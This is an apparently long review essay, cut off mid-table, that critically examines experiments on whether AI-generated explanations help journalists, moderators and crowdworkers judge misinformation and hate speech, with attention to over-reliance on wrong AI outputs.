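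Professional fact-checkers responded less favourably to QRAFT, a system in which several language-model agents plan, write and edit a full fact-checking article. They preferred articles written by people, as Truong and Tian note. QRAFT did beat other systems on automatic measures and cited more than 90 per cent of the available evidence, according to *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that helped develop the system. Full articles are harder to write than short summaries, which may partly explain the less favourable response.

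### What ratings cannot show

The study had no label-only condition, so it can't show how much the questions, evidence and summaries added to a bare verdict. It also didn't measure whether the journalists caught wrong verdicts, which is important because the system is often wrong by two labels or more.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that high ratings can't stand in for such a test. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to judge from photos whether meals were high in fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and another showed photos of similar meals. Overall, explanations raised accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent compared with advice alone. People gave the AI higher trust ratings when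 it listed ingredients, but when its advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48 per cent of the time with the lists, against 63 per cent with the photos.

Ratings can even fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming a US state pension. One group got useful explanations, another got explanations that added no information, and a third got none. People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the useful ones. In a later test without help, the group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given empty ones, which did no better than the group given none.

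Neither experiment involved journalists, and professional fact-checkers may be better at spotting an empty explanation in their own field. The researchers could have tested this by giving the 103 journalists claims to judge.

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) did measure accuracy, though with members of the public. It tested a similar system, which can also split claims into smaller questions. The 961 participants used the tool, searched for themselves or read unrelated news. Both versions of the tool, one with a verdict and one that only guided people through the evidence, produced the largest immediate gains in accuracy. Ten days later, without the tool and on new claims, its users did no better than people who had read unrelated news, while those who had searched for themselves still did well. This should concern newsrooms that hope to train staff with such a tool, though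 it may not matter to journalists who keep using it.

A fair test of the Wisconsin system would give two groups of journalists the same mix of right and wrong verdicts, one group with the full explanation and the other with only the label, and count how many wrong verdicts each group accepted. An earlier experiment in Berlin measured journalists' accuracy directly.

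## A Berlin experiment comparing journalists and crowdworkers

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers to judge the same eight news articles before and after seeing an AI system's rating. The crowdworkers' accuracy rose by nine percentage points and the journalists' by one. Journalists who also saw an explanation gave the system better ratings than those who didn't, but showed no sign of judging the articles better. With so few journalists, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

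### A simulated system with explanations written by people

The researchers, most of them at Technische Universität Berlin, recruited the journalists through media outlets that work with their institute. The crowdworkers came from Crowdee, a website for paid online tasks. The researchers chose the articles, which dealt with the environment, crime and gender, from Snopes and PolitiFact.

Participants first rated how truthful an article was. A dashboard then showed them the system's rating, from 0 to 100 per cent, and they rated the article again. The researchers chose the system's ratings themselves, without a classifier, after experts in media and computer science had labelled the articles by hand. Six of the eight ratings were right. The other two were deliberately wrong, with one true article rated as fake and one fake article rated as true. For these two, the researchers picked articles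 that were clearly true or clearly fake, so that people had a fair chance of noticing the error.

Each participant used one of three versions of the dashboard:

- **Label only:** the article, its source and date, and the system's rating.
- **Highlights:** the same, with statements worth checking marked in yellow and emotional language in cyan. This version also rated the text as easy, medium or hard to read, because some research has found longer sentences and scientific terms more often in reliable outlets.
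- **Rationale:** the label-only version plus a short written reason why the article was true or false.

The researchers marked the highlights themselves and took the rationales from human sources, such as the summaries at the top of Snopes articles. They describe these rationales as an idealised version of what a future system might offer. The rationales gave participants a fact-checker's findings as well as a reason for the label, and the findings alone could make participants more accurate. A language model's rationale can contain errors even when the label is right, so a real tool might help less. The experiment also can't measure faithfulness, because there was no model whose reasons the explanations could report.

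### Accuracy with and without the system

The simulated system was right about six of the eight articles, or 75 per cent. Crowdworkers scored 73 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the dashboard, which was also better than the system alone. Journalists went from 88 to 89 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 27 journalists each judging eight articles, that is about two more correct answers out of 216.

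These figures combine all three versions, so the crowdworkers' gain includes people who saw no explanation. The researchers compared journalists with crowdworkers within each version, but they don't report whether crowdworkers who saw rationales were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the label. Journalists did significantly better than crowdworkers in the highlights version (p = 0.02). The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually call a gap significant when the p-value is below 0.05. In the rationale version the gap was not significant (p = 0.32), and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that rationales brought crowdworkers close to expert level.

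But the gap was not significant in the label-only version either (p = 0.06), so by the same reasoning, a label alone would also have brought crowdworkers close to expert level. A gap can fail to reach significance simply because one group is tiny.

The groups of journalists were very small. The main text gives 8, 9 and 10 journalists in the three versions, while an appendix table gives 10, 7 and 10. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The abstract states that rationales do not influence experts' performance, but it would be safer to conclude that the researchers found no influence in an experiment that could reliably detect only a very large one.

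The journalists also had little room to improve, since they already got about seven of the eight articles right. The system was less accurate than they were. It could help them only with the few articles they had misjudged, and it could mislead them about two others. Some journalists may have remembered the original fact-checks. Harder articles would have made a better test, because fact-checkers seldom need help with a story they can judge immediately.

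### Better ratings for the explanations

After each article and at the end, participants rated how understandable and useful the explanations were and how much they trusted the system. The table shows which explanations were rated significantly higher than the label-only version. "Both" means highlights and rationales.

| | Crowdworkers, per article | Crowdworkers, overall | Journalists, per article | Journalists, overall |
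|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Both | Rationales only | Neither | Both |
| Usefulness | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Trust | Both | Both | Neither | Both |

Journalists' overall trust ratings were higher with explanations, but the rise in their ratings after each article was not significant. Perhaps they came to think better of the system as a whole without trusting its individual verdicts more. Or the final questionnaire, with 16 statements on trust, may have measured trust more reliably than the two statements after each article, making a difference easier to detect among so few people.

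Both questionnaires also mixed trust with understanding. One of the two statements after each article was "I understand what the AI-system does", and six of the 16 statements at the end were about understanding or the quality of the explanations. People who have just read an explanation will tend to agree with such statements, whether or not they would rely on the system.

The usefulness ratings have a similar weakness. Participants in the label-only group had to rate how useful "the explainability features" were, although their version had none. They were likely to give low scores, so even a poor explanation might have been rated higher.

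### The two mislabelled articles

Schmitt and colleagues warn in their abstract that explanations can lead crowdworkers to "blindly trust the AI system when its predictions are wrong". This would be a severe form of over-reliance, and the two mislabelled articles were there to detect it. The main measure was how far people moved towards the system's rating. Write *r* for a person's first rating, *s* for their second and *a* for the system's. Then:

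- AI preference = (*s* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*)

The score measures how far people moved toward the system's rating, not how many wrong labels they accepted. Suppose the system rates a true article at only 10 per cent. A reader who first rates it at 90 and then at 50 has moved halfway to the system's rating and scores 0.5. A reader who moves only from 90 to 60 scores 0.375 and still thinks the article is more true than false. A reader who rates it at 12 both times scores 0, despite being about as wrong as the system. Results below 0 are counted as 0, and results above 1 as 1. If the first rating equals the system's, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers give 1 to people who keep that rating and 0 to people who move away from it.

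Both groups moved less towards the system's ratings on the mislabelled articles than on the others, so they resisted the wrong ratings to some extent. Compared with clearly fake articles that the system had labelled correctly, the movement was 0.92 standard deviations smaller for journalists and 0.66 smaller for crowdworkers. Schmitt and colleagues also report that journalists followed the wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did, but they give no statistical test of that difference.

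However, this resistance was only partial. After seeing the dashboard, both journalists and crowdworkers became less accurate on the mislabelled articles and more accurate on every other kind. The journalists' one-point gain is therefore the net result of some improvements and some new mistakes. A system that was wrong more often could have made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

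Even so, the overall accuracies show that "blindly" is too strong for the average crowdworker. After seeing the wrong rating, crowdworkers still judged the mislabelled articles correctly at least 28 per cent of the time, and journalists at least 56 per cent. If a group got all six correctly labelled articles right, its overall accuracy *A* would be (6 + 2*m*) / 8, where *m* is the share of mislabelled articles it got right. This gives *m* = 4*A* − 3, and *A* was 0.82 for crowdworkers and 0.89 for journalists. These values of *m* are minimums because a group that missed any of the six would need a higher *m* to reach the same *A*.

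The published results also don't show that explanations caused the over-reliance. The analysis of the mislabelled articles combines all three versions, so about a third of the participants had seen no explanation, and a wrong rating can mislead people without one. The researchers don't report whether people who saw explanations accepted more wrong ratings than the label-only group. They nevertheless link over-reliance specifically to the rationale version in their discussion. They may be right, but the evidence in the paper supports only the weaker claim that seeing the system's output made both journalists and crowdworkers less accurate when the output was wrong.

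The paper also doesn't explain what the rationales for the two mislabelled articles contained. A rationale that supported the wrong label must have been false or misleading, so it was hardly an ideal explanation, and it would have increased over-reliance. One that gave the real facts would have contradicted the label, which should have reduced over-reliance by helping people notice the error.

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that media literacy protects people from over-reliance. They measured it by asking participants to rate their own skills, such as identifying misinformation in the news. Journalists who rated themselves highly lost less accuracy on the mislabelled articles, but this result comes from dividing 27 people into three groups. In the discussion, they also say that journalists had significantly higher media literacy than crowdworkers, yet the averages in the appendix are 5.67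 out of 7 for journalists and 5.73 for crowdworkers. These self-ratings therefore don't explain why journalists were better at judging the articles.

### A second paper about the same participants

A year later, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) concluded more cautiously that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance" and can lead to overconfidence. It also reports that, among both journalists and crowdworkers, people who saw rationales had a higher median accuracy, but their accuracy varied more.

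Both papers report the same experiment. Each starts with 600 participants and excludes 167, and several of their test statistics are identical. For example, both give 7525 for the comparison of usefulness ratings between highlights and label only. That number is calculated by ranking all participants' ratings, so a new group would be very unlikely to reproduce it along with the other statistics. *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), a notice from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, confirms that the later paper incorporates the earlier study. A third publication, Schmitt, Csomor and colleagues' *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations* (2024), presents the testing software and again reports on 433 participants, 27 of them journalists. All three publications should count as one experiment.

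According to the 2024 paper, rationales made crowdworkers more accurate, while the 2025 paper found no consistent benefit from explanations. The second conclusion fits the evidence better, because neither paper reports a direct comparison of accuracy with rationales and accuracy with labels alone.

The wider variation could matter to a newsroom that wants its staff to reach consistent verdicts. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues suggest that rationales left more room for individual interpretation. But they report no test of the difference in spread, and for journalists that difference is based on about ten people. Each judged eight articles, so a single different answer would change a journalist's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. On overconfidence, the paper reports no measure of how confident people were in their answers. Its discussion of trust in wrong output cites the 2024 paper and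 adds no independent evidence.

The 2025 paper adds an analysis of what participants wrote in their own words. About 20 per cent of the label-only group asked how the system had arrived at its ratings, compared with 10 per cent of the highlights group and 8 per cent of the rationale group. Participants mentioned the source's reputation in about 69 per cent of answers about how they usually judge whether news is reliable. Many wanted more information about the source, such as a link to the original article or the publisher's political leanings. In the later experiment by Warren and colleagues, crowdworkers tried to work out how reliable the evidence was even when the researchers had hidden where it came from. Lay readers therefore seem to share some of the fact-checkers' interest in sources, and highlights or a short rationale may not satisfy it.

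### Earlier experiments with lay readers

Researchers had already tested explanations of misinformation labels on members of the public, mostly using older kinds of explanation, and found small or mixed effects.

In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) asked 1,473 Americans how likely they were to share 20 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, another saw a warning on every false headline, and a third saw the same warnings with an explanation of how AI and ordinary people had supposedly produced them. The explanation was the same for every false headline, so it gave no reason why a particular one was false. On a six-point scale, warnings widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.14 points, and warnings with explanations widened it by 0.22.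 The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, and the explanation did not raise trust. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues cite this study as finding that explanations make warnings more effective, but it did not establish that.

*XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim and Perrault, 2023) showed 180 crowdworkers 12 political headlines with correct labels. One group saw only the labels, and five others each saw a different mock-up of an explanation as well. Three of the mock-ups showed which words had influenced the label, and the other two quoted social media comments or news articles. Only the mock-up of SHAP, a method that shows how strongly each word pushes the score towards true or false, raised agreement with the labels, from 3.24 to 3.49 on a four-point scale. None of the explanations affected people's willingness to share the headlines. Answers varied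 less with SHAP and a similar method called LIME than with labels alone, whereas in Berlin accuracy varied more with rationales. The labels were always right in this experiment and in the one by Epstein and colleagues, so neither experiment could be used to detect over-reliance.

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues describe two other experiments. Linder and colleagues (2021) found that more detailed explanations helped people understand a fact-checking system but took more time and attention. Nguyen and colleagues (2018) found that wrong predictions often made people less accurate, although they improved when they could interact with those predictions.

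*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) did include wrong labels. The researchers trained real classifiers and arranged the stories so that one prediction in four was wrong. The 201 crowdworkers in the analysis each had to find 12 true stories to share. Among people who saw every type of explanation, 75 per cent of the shared stories were true, compared with 68 per cent among people with no AI help. The explanations brought no significant gain over the predictions alone.

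People who saw only highlighted keywords as an explanation agreed with the system on 51 per cent of stories, against roughly 70 per cent in the other groups. Mohseni and colleagues consider this a sensible reaction, because participants could see that the system was responding to keywords. But a story counted as agreement only if the participant had opened the prediction, and this group opened fewer predictions than the group with every explanation, so some of them may have ignored the system. The system was right 75 per cent of the time. People who saw predictions without explanations guessed 53 per cent, and those who saw highlighted keywords guessed 46 per cent, so the highlights lowered trust in a system that people were already likely to underestimate.

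## Hate-speech explanations tested on professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues collected 2,400 judgements from each of 25 content moderators at Snapchat, compared with only eight from each of the 27 journalists in the Berlin experiment. Explanations that tagged the offending words made the moderators about 7 per cent faster. Showing them the policy rule that a post supposedly broke had no effect on their speed, and neither kind of explanation measurably changed their accuracy.

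Evidence from tests of hate-speech explanations on professional moderators is rare. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 14 publications on language models in moderation and found only one with first-hand evidence from people.

Speed matters to platforms because they have far more suspect posts than their moderators can read. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated a system in which classifiers rank tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported having, the simulated system reduced users' exposure to hate speech by only about a quarter.

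### Three ways of showing a post

Each Snapchat moderator judged 800 posts without any explanation, 800 with a policy rule, which the researchers call a generic explanation, and 800 with tagged passages, which they call a structured explanation. For the post "Immigrants are parasites", the rule would be a general paragraph against dehumanising comparisons. The tags would mark "Immigrants" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the comparison.

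The moderators decided whether each post broke the policy. The researchers told them to judge the post, not the explanation, and warned them that the software was recording their times. No moderator saw the same post twice, and each block of 800 posts appeared equally often in every setting, so the results can't be due to one setting having easier posts.

No condition showed moderators only a label, because those who saw no explanation saw no label either. The condition that showed the policy rule came closest. The rule indicated that the system had classified the post as a violation, and of what kind, but it didn't point to anything in the post.

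### Speed and preferences

The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.32 seconds. The policy rule changed the time by 0.02 seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. Over eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing, tags would raise a moderator's output from about 1,590 posts to about 1,710.

| Number of moderators, out of 25 | Policy rule | Tags |
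|---|---|---|
| Significantly faster than without explanations | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
| Ignored them | 3 | 2 |
| Preferred this kind | 2 | 21 |

Most moderators (84 per cent) preferred the tags, although some complained about mistakes in them and said they still had to read the whole post for context. This preference fits the results on speed, but only nine moderators became significantly faster with the tags, so some preferred them without becoming significantly faster.

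Moderators also worked at very different speeds. Without explanations, the fastest averaged under 7 seconds a post and the slowest averaged 45 seconds. The statistical analysis gave each moderator a separate baseline speed but assumed that tags save everyone the same amount of time. The individual results suggest that the saving varied, so the average is probably less certain than the standard error implies.

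All three moderators who slowed down with tags had started the experiment with them. Of the nine who started with tags, three slowed down, four showed no significant change and two sped up. Of the 16 who saw tags later, seven sped up and none slowed down. The researchers think the moderators needed time to get used to the posts, which 48 per cent of them described as different from their usual work. If so, the unfamiliar posts may have slowed those three down, and not the tags. (One of the three also said they had ignored the tags.)

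This warm-up effect probably didn't create the saving. It could have made tags look better than they are if moderators had mostly seen them late, but tags came first for nine moderators and each of the other settings came first for eight.

### Gold explanations with simulated mistakes

The tags were gold explanations that people had written for an existing dataset. When the researchers planned the experiment, the best model for producing such tags, by Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, had a production F1 of 53 per cent. This score measures how closely a model's tags match the human ones, part by part. With tags from a model that was so often wrong, the experiment would have tested the model's mistakes more than the usefulness of tags.

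The score doesn't quite mean that half the explanations were wrong, though. People who tagged the same harmless posts scored only 62 per cent against one another, partly because they chose different but equally valid words. The posts were also unusually hard because their writers were trying to fool a classifier.

Models have improved since then. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) reports 70 per cent on the same dataset, but only 45 per cent for the best model on new combinations of targets and insults. In a simpler test, a model recognised "should be shot" as a threat in one post but missed it in another, whose writer was describing what some people believe about Indigenous Australians.

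To keep the Snapchat experiment realistic, the researchers added mistakes to one explanation in five. Half of these explanations were for harmless posts, such as "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The correct explanation tags "Shut up" as a negative stance because the writer rejects the insult, so the post is allowed. The wrong one omits that tag, so the post appears to break the rule.

The other wrong explanations were attached to hateful posts. In one post, the writer says that Muslim countries are full of terrorists, and the wrong explanation marks the writer's boyfriend as the target. A moderator who believed this would still correctly call the post a violation. Therefore, only the harmless posts, 80 in each setting, could show whether a wrong explanation leads to a wrong decision.

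Overall accuracy is not very informative here. Nine posts in ten broke the policy, so a moderator who always answered "violation" would have scored 90 per cent. Without explanations, the best moderator scored 92 per cent and the worst 73. (The researchers scored these decisions against crowdworkers' labels, and a professional who disagreed with a crowdworker may sometimes have been right.)

The comparison on the harmless posts is more useful, and it also showed no significant change. With 25 moderators and 80 posts, each setting produced 2,000 judgements, enough to detect a drop of roughly three percentage points if the judgements were independent. Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, so a somewhat larger drop could have gone unnoticed. Even so, this is much better evidence than the two mislabelled articles in Berlin.

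A real review queue would contain far more false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues found that even among the 0.5 per cent of tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful, 38 per cent on average were offensive but not hateful. The Snapchat result therefore applies to a system considerably better than the ones they tested.

### Why the wrong explanations did little harm

The moderators' experience probably helped. None was a new hire, and all had reviewed abusive posts before and knew the policy, so they could reach a decision without the explanation and notice when it didn't match their own judgment. Crowdworkers have to learn the rules during the experiment, and Calabrese, Neves and colleagues mention earlier work in which wrong explanations changed crowdworkers' minds about whether content was hateful.

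A moderator can also check a tag at a glance, because the words it describes are in the post. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the answer. In their maze example, a system claims that there is a way out and draws the path, which anyone can quickly follow to check the claim. They argue that highlights for toxic comments don't allow this kind of check, because highlights show which words influenced the model, not whether its label is right.

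Tags are easier to check than plain highlights because each is a claim about the post. If a tag marks the boyfriend as the target, a reader can see that it is wrong. But some tags still require judgement. The model by Calabrese, Ross and Lapata tagged "they steal natural resources" as a dehumanising comparison, whereas the human annotation labelled it a derogatory opinion, and their policy partly supports both readings.

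Tags also don't show what the system missed. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to point out relevant features of a text that an earlier recommendation did not account for. They report that this improved people's decisions in a moderation experiment.

The Snapchat experiment didn't test these reasons separately. Another possible reason is that moderators already misjudged many of the harmless posts without help, so a wrong explanation couldn't make those decisions worse. The paper doesn't discuss this.

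### Intent tags and less experienced reviewers

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found in *Hate Explained* that tags made people more accurate but slower. They call the 100 participants moderators, and in an appendix describe them as professionals trained to handle hate speech. However, they recruited the participants through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and list only gender, age, country and native English as selection criteria. It is safer to treat the participants as crowdworkers. The study did involve five senior moderators, who chose the posts.

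Some participants saw intent tags, which mark words as derogation, a threat, a hate crime, a comparison or animosity. Others saw group tags, which mark mentions of social groups. A model trained on GPT-4o's annotations produced both kinds of tags, so they were not gold-standard explanations.

| What participants saw | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per post | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67 | 27 | – |
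| Classifier's probability | 71 | 32 | – |
| Intent tags | 79 | 33 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66 | 38 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68 | 34 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64 | 40 | 2.54 |

According to the abstract, intent tags helped moderators outperform classifiers by 12.9 per cent. The moderators were 79 per cent accurate and the classifier 70 per cent, a difference of nine percentage points. The abstract also reports a 41 per cent increase in perceived helpfulness, but this compares ratings for real intent tags with ratings for random ones, which are a weak baseline.

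Every intent tag names a form of hate speech, so it also reveals the system's label. The setting with the classifier's probability is closest to a label-only condition, and intent tags scored eight points higher. This suggests that the tags provide useful information beyond the label, but the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

It also doesn't report separately how participants did when the tags were wrong, but they must have corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier misjudged 30 out of 100 posts. Even if participants got the other 70 right, they needed to judge at least nine of those 30 correctly to reach 79.

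Part of the extra time may have gone into rating the tags, which people who saw only the post didn't have to do. People who saw random intent tags and gave the same ratings took five seconds longer than those who saw real ones. But in *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) also found that explanations slowed crowdworkers down, by four to five seconds a post. Rationales written by experts raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and rationales from GPT-3.5, a much older model than today's, raised it by 2.4. Naming only the targeted group slowed them about as much and didn't improve accuracy. That fits the weak result for group tags, since mentioning a group doesn't make a post hateful.

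Less experienced reviewers may therefore use explanations to think longer about a post, while professionals use them to find the important words faster. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What carries over to journalists

Media-monitoring analysts have the most in common with the Snapchat moderators, particularly if they sort posts using written definitions. If tags saved them as much time, sorting 10,000 posts would take nearly four hours less than the usual 50 or so. Newsroom staff who moderate readers' comments also do similar work. The review *FAccT-Checked* (2026) describes tools that sort comments into publishable, unacceptable and potentially unsafe, so that staff can concentrate on the worst ones. Tags could refer to the newsroom's own comment rules.

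A reporter deciding whether to call a politician's statement hateful often has no fixed policy to apply, and gains nothing from deciding a second faster. Much of a tag's meaning also depends on a policy. The Snapchat researchers had to relabel some posts because social media platforms forbid threats against anyone, while the dataset's policy covers only protected groups.

Without a policy, tags can support the description "he compared immigrants to parasites", which readers can check against the quotation. Tags can't establish that the comparison is hate speech without a definition, and the reporter has to defend the choice of definition. The policy rule didn't help moderators who already knew it, but it could be more useful than tags to a newspaper's readers.

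Explanations may also influence people more when they have no fixed rule to apply. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people judged the political leaning of news. Explanations from GPT-4 made them more confident and often moved them towards its answers, including some that differed from the reference labels. Those labels described the publisher as a whole and could be wrong about a single article, so not every such move was a mistake.

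Reviewing hateful posts is also unpleasant, and explanations can reduce the strain. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), 283 crowdworkers judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people. On a scale from 6 to 30, negative feelings rose by 1.7 points with highlighted words and by 3.4 without explanations. The researchers suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without reading the whole sentence. That may be a relief to an analyst, but a journalist who intends to quote the post has to read all of it. The people who saw highlights also judged only 48 per cent of the tweets correctly, which is no better than guessing, since half of the tweets were hateful.

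Tags are least useful for false claims, because the evidence that a fact-checker needs lies outside the post.

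## ChatGPT explanations compared with source passages

Checking a factual claim is much faster with an AI-written explanation of the sources than with the sources themselves. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, crowdworkers who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as those who read passages from Wikipedia. But the explanations improved accuracy only when ChatGPT was right. When it was wrong, crowdworkers who read them did worse than people who had no help.

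### Five groups checking difficult claims

In 2023, the researchers gave each of 80 crowdworkers 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection that other crowdworkers based on Wikipedia articles and designed to fool people. The researchers kept only claims that took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to verify. They set no time limit and discouraged participants from searching online.

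Each participant belonged to one of five groups of 16:

- **Claim only:** no help.
- **Passages:** the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system ranked as most relevant.
- **Explanation:** ChatGPT's verdict with a short paragraph of reasons, which it generated from the same ten paragraphs.
- **Contrastive explanation:** one paragraph arguing for the claim and one against it, with no overall verdict.
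- **Passages and explanation:** both together, with citations linking the explanation to the passages.

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Its verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims with the passages and 59.5 per cent without them.

People with no help judged 59 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 73 per cent with source passages and 74 per cent with ChatGPT explanations. The one-point difference between passages and explanations could easily be due to chance. But people were much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with passages.

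The researchers then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had misjudged:

| Accuracy (%) | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Contrastive explanation | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people judged only 35 per cent of the claims correctly, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

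Some participants caught ChatGPT's mistakes, most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim, worded in a roundabout way, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Such contradictions accounted for 41 per cent of the cases where people overruled a wrong explanation. Participants who overruled correct explanations were mostly guessing or relying on what they thought they knew. For example, one accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour.

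No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without the reasons, so this experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations themselves.

### Showing both sides, or showing everything

Contrastive explanations reduced over-reliance on ChatGPT. On claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, accuracy rose from 35 per cent with ordinary explanations to 56 per cent with contrastive ones. But on claims it had judged correctly, accuracy fell from 87 to 73 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. In both cases, accuracy with contrastive explanations was no better than with source passages.

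People given a contrastive explanation have to choose between two arguments, and a language model can make up a fact to support the weaker one. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. The paragraph supporting the claim repeated that rank, the one against it ranked him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Fifth was correct, but nobody could have known that from the two paragraphs alone. About 42 per cent of participants' written reasons referred to which side seemed stronger, and a false argument can seem stronger if it is well written.

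In another 27 per cent, people noticed that both sides supported the same answer. For a false claim about "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*, even the paragraph supporting the claim said there was more than one sled. A contrastive explanation can also show a fact-checker what to look up, such as Torre's ranking. The experiment didn't test this use, because participants weren't supposed to look anything up.

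With both the passages and the explanation, people took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with passages alone. Si and colleagues conclude that the combination offered no extra benefit. They also write in their introduction that it significantly reduced over-reliance, but the rise from 35 to 43 per cent in their test could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

It is also too early to rule out a benefit. Weighting the two accuracy figures by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 77 per cent for the combination and 74 per cent for passages alone. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

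A small Chinese experiment in *CANDY* (2025) found that participants were most accurate when they used GPT-4o with web search. For recent claims, those with master's-level education were 87 per cent accurate with this combination, compared with 83 per cent with GPT-4o alone and 82 per cent with a search engine. However, each figure comes from only three people, and the paper doesn't report what happened when GPT-4o was wrong.

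### How accurate the model has to be

Whether explanations beat passages on average depends on how often the model is right. Write *p* for that share. With the rates in the table, the expected accuracy is:

- Explanations: 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*)
- Passages: 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*)

People shown explanations scored 8 points higher than people shown passages on claims that ChatGPT judged correctly, and 19 points lower on claims that it misjudged. If *p* is the share of claims that ChatGPT judges correctly, explanations produce the higher average when 0.08*p* is greater than 0.19(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.19 / 0.27, about 70 per cent. ChatGPT judged 78 per cent of claims correctly, only a little above this threshold, so it makes sense that the two groups had nearly the same average.

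Suppose a newer model is right 95 per cent of the time and people respond to its explanations as they did to ChatGPT's. On 1,000 claims, readers would make roughly 160 mistakes with explanations and 220 with passages. But on the 50 claims the model got wrong, they would make about 33 mistakes with explanations and 23 with passages. A better model raises readers' average accuracy because it gives fewer wrong explanations, but each wrong explanation is still as likely to mislead its reader.

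People who use the same tool may also make the same mistakes. If a reporter and an editor read the same wrong explanation, the editor is less likely to catch the reporter's error than if one of them had read the sources.

The 70 per cent figure is rough. Based on the variation among participants, the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. If it were zero, explanations would never do better than passages, however good the model.

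The calculation also assumes that the accuracy rates stay the same as models improve. They may not, because people caught many of ChatGPT's mistakes by spotting contradictions, and a better model will probably contradict itself less. If people caught none of the wrong explanations, the break-even point would rise from 70 to 87 per cent. But clearer explanations might also help people more when the model is right, which would lower the break-even point.

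Finally, the calculation gives all errors equal weight, but a newsroom may consider it much worse to publish a false claim than to drop a true one. The published rates don't show which of these errors people made, and a model may make one far more often than the other. For example, in an earlier experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), ChatGPT 3.5 recognised 90 per cent of false headlines, but called 20 per cent of true ones false and was unsure about another 65 per cent.

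### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did include a label-only condition. In the study, 308 American crowdworkers each received eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. They didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, including those supporting wrong answers. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real, mostly accurate pages.

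| Participants who gave Theta's answer (%) | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

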